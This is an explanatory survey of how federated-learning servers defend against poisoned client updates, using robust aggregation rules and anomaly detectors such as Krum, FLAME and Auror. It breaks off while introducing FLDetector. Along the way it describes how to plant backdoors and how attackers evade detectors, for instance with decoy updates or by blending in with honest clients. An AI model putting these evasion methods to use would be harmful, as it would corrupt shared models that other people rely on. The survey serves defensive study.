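# Anomaly detection and robust estimation as defences against poisoning in distributed learning

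## What can the server see of a poisoning attack?

In distributed learning, many computers train a single machine-learning model together, each working on its own share of the data. The computers may all belong to one company, or to thousands of owners who have no particular reason to trust one another. In the second case, a participant can poison the shared model by sending false contributions that damage it or plant a hidden behaviour in it. Most defences against poisoning use one of two ideas from statistics. Robust estimation replaces the average of the contributions with a summary that a minority of false ones cannot move far. Anomaly detection looks for contributors who behave abnormally and excludes them or gives them less weight.

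The problem is most severe in federated learning, where the data's owners do not share it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph would make good training data but is private and often too large to upload. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, widened the definition to any group of "clients" that train a model together under a central server while each keeps its own raw data. By then both Google and Apple were using the method in their phone keyboards.

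### One round of training

A model can be treated here as a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's errors on some data. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to change each parameter to increase the loss, and how steeply the loss rises, so a small step in the opposite direction reduces the loss.

Federated training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some clients and sends them the current parameters. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, a vector with one entry for each of the model's d parameters. The server combines the updates into a single change using an aggregation rule, applies it to the shared model, and starts the next round. The usual rule is an average weighted by each client's number of training examples, so a hospital with 8,000 scans counts four times as much as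 one with 2,000. With equal weights, the average is (1/n)·Σgᵢ, where gᵢ is client i's update and n is the number of clients whose updates reach the server in that round.

McMahan and colleagues compared two ways for a client to compute the update it sends to the server. In FedSGD, the simpler one, the client computes a single gradient and sends that. In FedAvg, it takes many gradient steps on its own data and sends the difference between its final model and the model it received. FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds in their experiments, which matters when the clients are phones on slow connections.

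Every client begins the round from the same model because averaging separately trained models can fail otherwise. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition models on 600 examples each. The average of the two was a bad model when they had started from different random parameters, but it did better than either of them on the full training set when they had started from the same parameters. The common start also lets the server compare the updates with one another, and it could hardly identify an unusual update without doing so.

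Plain distributed gradient descent is older than federated learning. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a parameter server with a set of worker machines, each of which computes one gradient per round on a sample drawn uniformly from the data. Every honest worker therefore sends an independent estimate of the same true gradient, and honest vectors differ only by sampling noise. Federated learning loses this property because the data is not shuffled between clients, so one client's data is not a random sample of everyone's. Under FedAvg, clients also take many local steps, which makes their updates even less like noisy estimates of a single quantity. This difference matters when reading the literature, because most work on the direct corruption of updates was developed for FedSGD, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025),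 a benchmark of attacks and defences.

### A few institutions or a great many devices

Federated systems come in two main kinds. In cross-silo learning, the clients are organisations, such as hospitals or banks, and typically all of them take part in every round. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or other small devices, and the server samples a tiny fraction of them each round. The figures below are typical values from Avent and colleagues, with a data centre for comparison.

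| | Data centre | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | 1–1,000 machines | 2–100 organisations | up to 10¹⁰ devices |
| Taking part in a round | almost all available | almost all available | 50–5,000 |
| Can the server recognise a client from one round to the next? | yes | yes | generally no |
| Who decides which data a client holds? | the operator | the client | the client |

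The third row is the most directly relevant to defence. When ten hospitals train a model together, the server has a record of what each hospital has sent since training began. A phone will probably contribute to a given model only once, so the server has to assess it from a single vector.

Sampling also makes the number of attackers, f, vary randomly from round to round. Suppose one device in a hundred is malicious. If the server samples 50 devices at random, about 60 per cent of rounds contain no attacker, and about 9 per cent contain two or more. With samples of 1,000, the number stays fairly close to ten. The share of attackers in a round, ε = f/n, can therefore exceed their share of the population, and attackers can also raise it deliberately. Wei and Liu (2024), in *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems*, note that a malicious device with steady power and fast wi-fi can keep itself always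 available, so that it is selected more often than an honest one.

The best-known systems in production are cross-device and run by technology companies. Cross-silo learning is still rare. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of cross-silo projects and found that establishing trust between the organisations was among the obstacles. The available remedies included a central coordinator and legal contracts. A hospital in a consortium is identifiable and can be sued, which is a kind of protection that no aggregation rule provides. However, this does little against an intruder in the hospital's network whom the hospital has not noticed.

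### Vectors without data

In either setting, the server knows the model it sent out and sees the n vectors that came back, but it does not see the data or the training. In a conventional system, a defender could inspect the training set and remove the mislabelled pictures. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, point out that classical anomaly detection depends on such inspection and does not carry over to federated learning, since the server has neither access to the clients' data nor control over them. The server also cannot check the number of examples that sets a client's weight in the average.

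Replicating a client's work is not a practical way for the server to verify it. Blanchard and colleagues considered this standard remedy for faulty machines, in which several machines carry out the same step and compare the results. If they all recompute the gradient on the same data, distributing the work is pointless. If they only vote on which update to accept, none of them can tell whether that update came from real data. Federated learning rules out the first option because the data may not leave the client.

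The vectors do carry traces of the data used to compute them, however, and a server can look for signs of poisoning in those traces. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model with one input per word in the vocabulary, where the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. (This leak is also a reason to hide individual updates from the server, which removes most of the evidence.) The traces are seldom that easy to read. One of the small image models in their experiments had 1,663,370 parameters, and no single entry in a vector of that length has an obvious meaning. In practice, the server compares vectors by their length, their direction, and how close they are to each other or to some reference of its own.

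### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

An attacker who controls a client can corrupt training at either of two points. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the client's examples and lets the training software run as usual. The simplest form is label flipping. In the version Zhang and colleagues describe for ten classes numbered 0 to 9, label l becomes 9 − l, so pictures of a 0 are labelled 9. The resulting update is a gradient computed correctly from false data.

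The alternative is to corrupt the update directly, which most of the literature calls model poisoning. The attacker may change the training procedure, multiply the finished update by a large factor, or skip training and send any d numbers. This attack is stronger because a client can send any vector that it could produce by training on bad data. Wei and Liu report the view that model poisoning therefore subsumes data poisoning. Data poisoning still matters because it requires less of the attacker. Someone who can mislabel the photographs on a phone may not be able to tamper with the training software that the manufacturer installed. Many attacks combine the two by training on poisoned examples and then enlarging the resulting update.

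Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack tries to make the model worse on all inputs, or to stop training from converging. A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, while the model otherwise works normally. Zhang and colleagues cite the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign with a particular sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. The attacker plants this behaviour by adding the sticker, called the trigger, to some training pictures and labelling them as speed-limit signs.

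A server with some test data of its own can measure the model's accuracy during training. A successful untargeted attack will eventually show up as a drop in accuracy, though this does not identify the attacker. A successful backdoor does not change the accuracy. To find it by testing, the server would need pictures of stop signs with the right sticker, and only the attacker knows which sticker that is.

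Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, call backdoors and other targeted attacks much weaker than untargeted ones because they affect only a subset of inputs. This comparison is fair as a measure of lost accuracy but a poor guide to harm, which depends on which inputs the attacker picks. The comparison also leaves out how hard the attack is to notice.

### The Byzantine client

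Proofs about defences need an exact statement of what the attacker can do, and the usual one comes from research on faulty computer systems. A Byzantine client can send anything. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, it also knows the whole system, including the aggregation rule and the vectors that the other clients are sending, and it can coordinate with other Byzantine clients. A client can also be Byzantine without malice, for example because its machine stalls or its sample is badly drawn. The model assumes that the server is reliable and that at most f clients are Byzantine.

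One such client is enough to control an average completely. Suppose nine of ten clients are honest and all send 1 in some coordinate. If the tenth wants the average to be −5, it sends −59, since (9 − 59)/10 = −5. It can do the same in every coordinate at once, and Blanchard and colleagues prove that the attack works on any weighted sum in which the attacker's weight is not zero. They add that the server could cancel the attack by setting that weight to zero, but only if it knew which client was Byzantine.

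Published attacks differ in how much the attacker must know about the other clients. Among those that Zhang and colleagues catalogue, sending random noise or a reversed gradient requires no such knowledge, while the subtler attacks use the mean and spread of the honest updates. An attacker could get those figures by eavesdropping. An attacker who controls several clients can also train them honestly first and use their updates to estimate what the other clients are sending. This works better when the clients' data are more alike.

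The assumed number of attackers is more open to doubt than their assumed knowledge. Khan and colleagues set the malicious share at 20 per cent in their experiments because earlier work commonly uses that figure. That share amounts to two compromised hospitals in a consortium of ten, but 200,000 compromised phones among a million, which is the low end of the cross-device range. They list ignoring this difference as one of the field's recurring mistakes. Assuming the worst is still reasonable for a proof, since a guarantee against a Byzantine client also covers every weaker attacker if f is not set too low, but it is less reasonable as a forecast of what a phone network will face.

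### Two questions about the same vectors

A server receives n vectors, at most f of them false, and can defend against the false ones in two ways. Robust estimation limits the bias of the aggregate, which is the distance between what the server computes and the average of the honest updates. This limit holds whatever the attackers send, and the server does not need to identify them. Anomaly detection tries to identify the attackers by giving each client a score or a verdict, but it can miss an attacker or flag an honest client (a false positive).

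The literature divides defences in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues sort them into robust aggregation, which computes a reliable output from a set of updates that includes malicious ones, and outlier detection, which identifies and removes abnormal updates. Raj and colleagues likewise say that robust aggregation does not need to identify hostile clients explicitly. They also claim that the most successful defences do identify them, but this needs to be settled by comparative tests.

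Anomaly detection and robust estimation are not cleanly separated. Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, scores every update by its distance to its nearest neighbours and keeps the one with the best score. Zhang and colleagues and Raj and colleagues class it as robust statistics, while Wei and Liu list it among the mechanisms for detecting and removing untrustworthy updates, and Khan and colleagues say that rules of its type "detect and discard malicious updates". Both descriptions are partly right. Krum scores individual clients, as a detector does, but its inventors proved a guarantee about the aggregate, and their proof explicitly allows for the chosen vector to have come from an attacker. Krum can therefore select an attacker's update without violating its guarantee, whereas the same selection would be a failure for a detector.

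An honest participant's updates can also look anomalous. Suppose nine hospitals treat mostly adults and the tenth treats children. The tenth hospital's updates will look odd in every round, and a detector that expels it will have removed an honest participant. A robust rule doesn't label any hospital as an attacker, but it may give the tenth hospital's updates little weight, and the finished model will then have learned less about children.

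## How can an average be made to withstand false updates?

Statisticians faced a milder form of the server's problem decades before federated learning. Scientific measurements contain gross errors, such as a misread dial or a misplaced decimal point, and a single large enough error ruins an average. Robust statistics provides replacements for the average that withstand such errors, and many robust aggregation rules apply one of these replacements to the clients' updates. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library with ten such rules, and treats estimating a mean from a set of vectors, some of them false, as a building block of robust federated learning.

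### Contamination and breakdown

Introductions to the subject still start from Peter Huber's contamination model of 1964, as Loh does in *Robust statistics* (2023). The model treats the data as a mixture:

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH

A share 1 − ε of the values comes from a well-behaved distribution Φ, usually normal, whose centre the statistician wants to know. The remaining share ε comes from an unknown distribution H. The mean of the mixture is (1 − ε) times the centre of Φ plus ε times the mean of H. Since the mean of H can be anything, so can the mean of the mixture, however small ε is.

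Byzantine clients are harder to defend against than Huber's errors because they can choose their updates in response to the honest ones. An aggregation rule therefore has to withstand any choice of f false vectors.

*A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971) defined the breakdown point, the standard measure of how much contamination a statistic can take. It is the smallest share of false values that can move the statistic arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because a single false value is enough. The median stays within the range of the true values as long as they are the majority, so its breakdown point is one half. No rule can do better without further information. If five clients send 0 and five send 100, the server has no basis for deciding which five are honest. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes that fewer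 than half of the clients are dishonest (f < n/2), as no learning algorithm can give a general guarantee beyond that limit.

An averaging rule needs a high breakdown point, but that alone does not make it accurate. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that a server which outputs zero whatever the clients send is immune to attack but learns nothing. A useful rule must also stay close to the average of the honest updates when there are too few false ones to break it.

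### Replacements for the mean

The simplest approach is to treat each of the d coordinates as a separate list of n numbers. Write gᵢₖ for the k-th entry of client i's update. The coordinate-wise median then has the entries

med(g₁ₖ, g₂ₖ, …, gₙₖ), for k = 1, …, d.

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts each list, discards the b largest and the b smallest values, and averages the n − 2b values that remain. Both rules tolerate any f below n/2, but the trimmed mean needs b to be at least f, so the server must have an upper limit on the number of attackers. When b is at least f, any false value that remains lies between two honest ones. Both rules take little computation, since sorting a list takes on the order of n log n steps and the server does this d times.

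González and colleagues give a small example of the trimmed mean. Three honest clients send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), whose average is (4, 5, 6), and one attacker sends the negative of that average. With b = 1, the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values in each coordinate and averages the rest, which gives (2.5, 3.5, 4.5). This is closer to the honest average than the plain mean of (2, 2.5, 3), but still clearly off, because the rule discards an honest value along with each false one. In the first coordinate, it drops an honest 7 as well as the false −4.

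The geometric median treats an update as a single point in d-dimensional space. It is the point v that minimises the sum of the distances to all updates:

Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − v‖

The geometric median is the point v with the smallest total distance to the clients' updates. Minimising the squared distances instead would give the ordinary mean. Without the square, every update pulls on v with the same force however far away it is, so a minority cannot outpull the majority by sending distant updates. The geometric median therefore also tolerates any number f of malicious clients below n/2, where n is the number of clients. In one dimension (d = 1) it is the ordinary median, but in higher dimensions it can differ greatly from the coordinate-wise median. If three clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), while the geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the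 mean. No general formula exists for the geometric median, so the server has to approximate it in repeated passes, each taking about n·d operations.

Krum returns one of the updates it receives. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others,

s(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², over the n − f − 2 updates gⱼ closest to gᵢ,

and keeps the update with the lowest score. Blanchard and colleagues explain why the sum leaves out the most distant updates. Suppose the server added up the distances to all of them. Two attackers could then collude against eight honest clients whose average is 1.0. One sends −100 and the other sends −10.2, which is the average of all ten values including its own. The average minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server would choose −10.2. Another option is to examine every group of n − f updates and take the most compact one. This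 is more robust but hopelessly slow: with 100 clients and 20 attackers there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups.

Krum's original guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n for f attackers among n clients, so it allows three attackers among ten clients, while the median allows four. Its running time is of order n²(d + log n), because the server compares every pair of updates across all d coordinates. A thousand clients make almost half a million pairs.

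Krum returns a single client's update, so it also discards the work of all the other clients and keeps the full sampling noise of that one. Multi-Krum reduces the noise by averaging the m updates with the lowest scores. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) cites many papers whose authors prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, and several experiments in which it was more robust and trained faster.

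### Ten clients, two of them false

The rules are easiest to compare on a single coordinate. Eight honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. Two attackers join them, and the server correctly sets f = 2. With this setting, the trimmed mean drops the two lowest and two highest values, Krum scores each update by its distance to its six nearest neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages the eight updates with the lowest scores.

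| Rule | Both attackers send −100 | Both attackers send 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −19.2 | 0.96 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.0 | 0.91 |

The crude attack ruins the mean and barely affects the other rules. The median and the trimmed mean give the same result in both columns because they ignore how far out the extreme values are. Whatever the two attackers send, both results stay between 0.95 and 1.05. The attackers can cause an error of at most 0.05, but they can reach that limit without sending anything unusual.

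Krum does best against the crude attack and worst against the mild one. When the attackers send −100, the updates at 1.0 have the lowest score, 0.08, and those at 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.11. When the attackers send 0.8, their updates are close to those at 0.9, whose score falls to 0.05, so Krum returns 0.9. An honest client sent that value, but it is further from the honest average than any other value in the column.

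On the mild attack, the plain mean has the smallest error, at 0.04. A robust rule limits the harm attackers can do, but it loses some accuracy in rounds where they do little or nothing. Attackers who know the rule can still try to do as much harm as the limit allows.

### From one round to a trained model

An error of 0.05 in one round would hardly matter, but training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds. Sampling noise largely cancels out over that time because its direction changes each round, whereas attackers can push in the same direction every round, so their errors add up. Any guarantee about the finished model therefore requires a proof that this push is never strong enough to reverse the direction of the updates.

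Blanchard and colleagues gave such a proof for Krum. They assume that the honest clients' gradients are independent draws from one distribution, centred on the true gradient g, with an expected squared error of dσ². Their criterion has two parts. The expected aggregate must have a positive component along g, so that a small step against it reduces the loss on average. The aggregate also must not fluctuate much more than honest gradients do. Krum meets both conditions wherever

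‖g‖ > η·√d·σ,

where η depends only on n and f:

η² = 2·(n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2))

With ten clients, two of them attackers, η is 6, so the true gradient must be more than six times as long as the typical error in one client's estimate of it.

The difficult case in the proof is when Krum selects an attacker's update. That update's score must then be no higher than any honest client's. An honest client's score counts its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, which leaves f + 1 other updates further away, at least one of them honest. Every neighbour, false ones included, is therefore no further from the client than that honest update is. Distances between honest updates alone thus limit the honest scores, and so also the score of the selected false update, which means an attacker's update can be selected only if it is close to the honest ones.

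The convergence theorem further assumes that the loss is smooth, that the step size shrinks at a suitable pace, and that the loss slopes down towards the origin from far away. Under these conditions the gradient converges to zero. But the theorem also requires the inequality for ‖g‖ to hold everywhere, which is impossible near a minimum, where the gradient vanishes but the noise generally does not. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret their result as showing only that training reaches a region where the gradient has norm at most η·√d·σ. Inside that region the noise is large enough to hide an attacker, and the proof guarantees no further progress.

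Clients can lower this error floor by computing each gradient on more examples, since a batch b times larger divides σ by √b. Every honest client would need batches 36 times larger to cancel the factor of 6 in the ten-client case.

Yin and colleagues proved a comparable result for the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, and determined how low the floor can be. In their setting, each client holds N examples from one common distribution and uses the same ones in every round. For a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with at least a minimum curvature λ everywhere, the distance to the best possible parameters w* after T rounds satisfies

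‖w_T − w*‖ ≤ (1 − λ/(L + λ))ᵀ·‖w₀ − w*‖ + (2/λ)·Δ,

where L is an upper limit on the curvature. The first term measures what remains of the initial error and shrinks by a fixed factor each round. The second is the floor, and no amount of further training lowers it. If constants, logarithms and the dependence on d are left out, its size for the trimmed mean is

Δ ≈ ε/√N + 1/√(nN).

The second part of Δ is the ordinary statistical error from having only nN examples, and it would remain even if every client were honest. The first part comes from the attackers. With 100 clients holding 10,000 examples each, and one client in ten malicious, both parts equal 0.001. Increasing the number of clients to 10,000 would reduce the statistical part to 0.0001 but leave the attackers' part unchanged if one client in ten were still malicious. Only more data per client reduces both parts. Yin and colleagues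 also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate on such problems, so the loss of accuracy is not specific to the trimmed mean.

For the median, Δ has an additional term of order 1/N, because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. The term is negligible when each client has at least as many examples as there are clients, but may not be for phones with a few dozen examples each. However, the median doesn't need an estimate of f, and its proof only requires limits on the variance and skewness of the gradients, whereas the proof for the trimmed mean requires very large values to be exponentially rare. But the median's theorem applies only if there are several times more clients than parameters, which is not true of any federated system with a neural network. Both rules also lose accuracy as d grows. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates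 and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares their error with the best achievable rate and finds it larger by a factor of √d.

The rules can work well outside the conditions of the proofs. Yin and colleagues divided the MNIST collection of handwritten digits among 40 machines and had two of them flip their labels. A simple classifier trained with the plain mean reached 88.0 per cent accuracy without the attack and 76.8 per cent with it. Under attack, the median reached 87.2 per cent and the trimmed mean 86.9. The two machines sent values of moderate size, but these lowered the plain mean's accuracy because they pushed in a consistent direction round after round. The plain mean's advantage on the mild attack in the ten-client example therefore does not extend to every attack that avoids extreme values.

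### One coefficient for every rule

Blanchard and colleagues and Yin and colleagues each analysed particular rules. Allouah and colleagues separated the argument into two parts, so that one convergence theorem serves all of them. They call an aggregation rule F (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ‖² ≤ κ·V,

where ḡ is the average of the group and V is its variance, meaning the average squared distance of its members from ḡ. The left side is the squared bias if S happens to be the honest group. The inequality has to hold for every group because the server does not know which one is honest. In the ten-client example the honest variance is 0.015. The median's squared bias of 0.0025 is about 0.17 times that, and Krum's on the mild attack is 0.67 times. For the plain mean under the crude attack the ratio is about 27,000, and it has no upper limit.

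The theorem applies to clients that compute exact gradients on all their data. If G² is an upper limit on the variance of the honest gradients throughout training, then after T rounds the server has found a model at which the honest clients' average loss has a squared gradient of at most

4κG² + 4L·(initial loss − lowest possible loss)/T.

Again, one term vanishes with time, leaving a term proportional to κ, which depends on the aggregation rule, and to G², which measures how much the honest clients differ. If they all have the same data, G is zero, and training with any rule with finite κ eventually reaches a point where the gradient is zero.

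No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). This limit is ⅓ for two attackers among ten clients and 2 for four, and grows without bound as the share of attackers approaches half. The table shows what the known proofs guarantee in two cases. The figures for Krum and Multi-Krum follow from formulas by Bareilles and colleagues. The others follow from formulas listed in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026).

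| Rule | Guaranteed κ, 2 attackers in 10 | Guaranteed κ, 5 attackers in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.7 | 0.35 |
| Multi-Krum (m = n − f) | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Median and geometric median | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Krum | 7.8 | 6.2 |

As the fraction of attackers approaches zero, so does the bound on the trimmed mean's error. The bounds for the median, the geometric median and Krum do not, because these three can differ from the mean even when every client is honest. For example, if three honest clients send 0, 0 and 1, the median is 0 and the mean is ⅓.

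Each entry in the table is only an upper limit on the true worst case, so the entries cannot be used to rank the methods. Bareilles and colleagues show that some limits earlier work had presented as tight are loose, and they also supply lower limits. With two attackers in ten, the true coefficient lies between 1 and 7.8 for Krum and between 1.3 and 4.4 for Multi-Krum. These ranges overlap, so the preference for Multi-Krum still rests on experiments. Bareilles and colleagues do give the first proof that the usual version of Multi-Krum, which scores every update once, is robust, a question Blanchard and colleagues had left open almost nine years earlier.

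The lower limit for Multi-Krum comes from an example with ten clients, in which two send −1, six send 0 and two send slightly less than 1. The updates at −1 are slightly further from the rest, so Multi-Krum drops them and returns about 0.25. If the clients at −1 were honest and those near 1 were the attackers, the correct average was −0.25. The server could not have identified the attackers using any score based on distance.

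### The same idea with a different loss

The mean and the geometric median differ only in how they penalise distance. Both minimise a sum Σᵢ φ(‖gᵢ − v‖), with φ(r) = r²/2 for the mean and φ(r) = r for the geometric median. Statisticians call summaries of this kind M-estimators. Huber's own proposal from 1964 lies between the two:

φ(r) = r²/2 if r ≤ τ, and τr − τ²/2 if r > τ.

A client within distance τ of v pulls on it in proportion to its distance, as in the mean, but beyond τ the pull stops growing. Wang and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to centred clipping, a rule developed separately for distributed learning. In centred clipping, the server starts from a guess v, shortens every difference gᵢ − v longer than τ to length τ, moves v by the average of the results, and repeats. The guaranteed κ is 4.0 with two attackers in ten clients and 0.35 with five in a hundred. The second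 value is about the same as for the trimmed mean.

A distant client still biases the result after its pull is limited. In the ten-client example, Wang and colleagues' theory gives a τ of about 0.28. The two attackers at −100 then pull with a combined force of 0.56, which the eight honest clients balance when v reaches 0.93. Wang and colleagues show that this bias grows with the share of attackers and with the variance among honest clients.

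They propose a truncated quadratic loss, which stops increasing altogether beyond the threshold:

φ(r) = r²/2 if r ≤ τ, and τ²/2 if r > τ.

Under the truncated loss, a client further than τ from the centre has no influence on the aggregate. With the same τ, the aggregate under the crude attack is 1.0, exactly the honest average. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with 19 clients in two dimensions, nine of them Byzantine and clustered far from the rest. The Huber rule drifted away from the honest average even when it started there, while the truncated loss led back to it. This case favours truncation because the false updates were far beyond any sensible threshold. When the attackers in the ten-client example send 0.8, every client is within 0.28 of the centre, so both losses reduce to the plain mean and give 0.96.

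Truncation also makes the result depend on where the server starts. If it starts from the plain mean of −19.2 with τ = 0.28, no client is within range and v never moves. The theorem of Wang and colleagues avoids this with a threshold that starts wide and narrows as v approaches the honest average. However, the formula for the threshold uses the distance from v to the honest average and the variance of the honest updates, neither of which is available to the server. They therefore add a procedure for estimating the threshold, and report that the rule stays robust if the server always assumes that about half the clients are Byzantine. In their own experiments on three image datasets, the rule did better than competing rules in most cases. It also acts partly as a detection method, since it gives clients beyond the threshold a weight of zero, which in effect excludes them.

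## How does a server decide that a client is abnormal?

A rule with a truncated loss excludes distant clients as a side effect of estimating a centre. In anomaly detection, exclusion is the purpose.

### The parts of a detector

Most detectors have four parts. The feature is whatever the server measures about an update, such as its length or direction. The reference describes what that feature looks like for an honest client. The score measures how far a client is from the reference, and the threshold is the score beyond which the server acts. The server may drop the update for that round, give it less weight, or ban the client from the rest of training.

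With a very simple detector, the server could take the median update length in each round as normal and drop any client whose update is more than three times that length. This stops an attacker who sends −59 where everyone else sends 1. But an update of −1 has exactly the median length, so the server accepts it even though it points the opposite way from all the others.

The reference is the hardest part to get right, because the server never has a set of client updates that are known to be honest. It can compare a client with the other clients in the round, with the client's own past, with earlier rounds that it assumes were free of attackers, or with something from outside the federation. *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li and colleagues, 2022) takes the outside approach, using a model based on a public dataset and a second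 "auditor" model to pick out malicious updates when classifying heart recordings and human activities. In the better-known FLTrust, the server computes its own update on a small clean dataset. Both methods need suitable clean data, which the following five detectors do not require.

### Trusting the larger group

Auror is an early detector, from 2016. Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016), in *AUROR*, assumed that attackers can alter their own data but not the updates that the training software computes from it. Poisoned data disturbs some entries of an update much more than others. The server therefore looks for the disturbed entries before it looks for the attackers:

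1. For each entry k, it sorts the clients' values g₁ₖ, …, gₙₖ into two clusters.
2. If the centres of the two clusters are more than a threshold α apart, it marks the entry as "indicative".
3. It clusters the clients again, using only the indicative entries.
4. It treats the larger cluster as honest and trains the model without the clients in the other one.

This procedure requires an honest majority, since otherwise the larger cluster would contain the attackers. Shen and colleagues also report that detection is not accurate when the share of attackers is below a minimum that varies with the dataset. The right value of α depends on how the honest training data is distributed, and the server can't see that data.

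Auror was tested on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. Without a defence, attackers who made up 10 per cent of the clients could make the model misread a chosen digit up to 99 per cent of the time. With 10 to 30 per cent of clients malicious, Auror identified all of them, and the resulting model's accuracy was at most 3 per cent below that of a model trained without an attack. These are good results against attackers who only mislabel data, but they are weak evidence of how Auror would perform against attackers who design their updates to defeat the clustering.

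Attackers can use decoys to defeat a defence that sorts clients' vectors into two clusters. Some attackers send random vectors while the others plant a backdoor. The random vectors are so unlike the rest that the algorithm puts them in one cluster and everyone else's in the other, so the server discards the decoys and keeps the backdoor.

### Comparing angles, then limiting lengths

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, described this decoy attack and designed a defence that can withstand it. FLAME compares the directions of the vectors that clients send. For clients i and j, it computes the cosine distance

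cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos θᵢⱼ,

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between their vectors. The distance is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they are opposite.

The server then runs a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups of points and labels any point outside them as an outlier. Unlike the algorithm in Auror, it does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance. Nguyen and colleagues set the minimum cluster size at n/2 + 1. Two clusters of that size cannot exist among n clients, so the server finds at most one and treats every client outside it as an outlier. Decoys therefore cannot take up a second cluster in place of the backdoored updates.

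Multiplying an update by a hundred leaves its direction unchanged, so FLAME also limits length. The server takes the median length S of all n updates, including the rejected ones, and shortens every accepted update longer than S to that length. It then averages the results and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of λS to every parameter, where λ is a constant. The noise is meant to erase whatever remains of a backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues prove a result about this effect only for linear models, and rely on experiments for neural networks.

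Noise also damages the model, and detection in FLAME helps mainly by reducing the amount of noise needed. Nguyen and colleagues measured this on network traffic from household devices, with 40 attackers among 100 clients. Each cell in the table gives the backdoor's success rate, then the model's accuracy on its normal task, both in per cent.

| Noise level | Noise only | Noise and filtering | Noise, filtering and clipping |
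|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 80.5 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.08 | 3.5 / 66.7 | 0 / 66.7 | 0 / 100 |
| 0.10 | 0 / 54.2 | 0 / 66.1 | 0 / 87.6 |

Noise alone removed the backdoor only at a level that nearly halved the accuracy. With all three steps, a tenth of that noise removed it without reducing accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested FLAME against a backdoor attack that keeps the poisoned model close to normal ones during training. Without a defence, it succeeded on 82 to 100 per cent of the attacker's inputs across three tasks: predicting words, recognising pictures and detecting intrusions. FLAME reduced this to zero on all three and lowered normal accuracy by less than half a percentage point at most. In a further test, 40 attackers among 100 clients planted up to eight different backdoors at once. Every client that FLAME accepted was honest, and 95.2 per cent of those it flagged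 were malicious, which corresponds to 42 flagged clients, two of them honest. (Nguyen and colleagues call this percentage the true positive rate, but that term usually means the share of attackers that a detector catches.)

The filter did much worse when attackers tried to evade it. Each of 80 attackers among 200 clients poisoned a random share of its data, between 5 and 20 per cent, so their updates filled the gap between the honest updates and the most heavily poisoned ones. None of the clients the filter flagged was malicious. The reported rates imply that it accepted all 80 attackers and only about 40 of the 120 honest clients, which raised the attackers' share of the average from 40 per cent to about 67. With filtering alone, the backdoor succeeded every time. The complete defence still reduced its success to zero, although it caught almost no attackers. Nguyen and colleagues argue that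 attackers who move their updates close to honest ones also weaken the attack, and the noise can then remove what is left.

FLAME keeps no record from one round to the next. It can therefore handle phones that appear once and never return, and the number of attackers can vary as long as they remain a minority in each round. But because the server doesn't record which clients it flagged, the same attacker can try again in the next round.

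### Comparing a client with its own past

*FLDetector* (2022) describes a method for clients that take part repeatedly. An honest client trains on much the same data every round, so its update should change mainly because the shared model has changed. The server can try to predict that change. If wₜ denotes the shared model's parameters in round t, and clients send gradients, then calculus gives the exact relation

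gᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t−1) + Hᵢ·(wₜ − wₜ₋₁).

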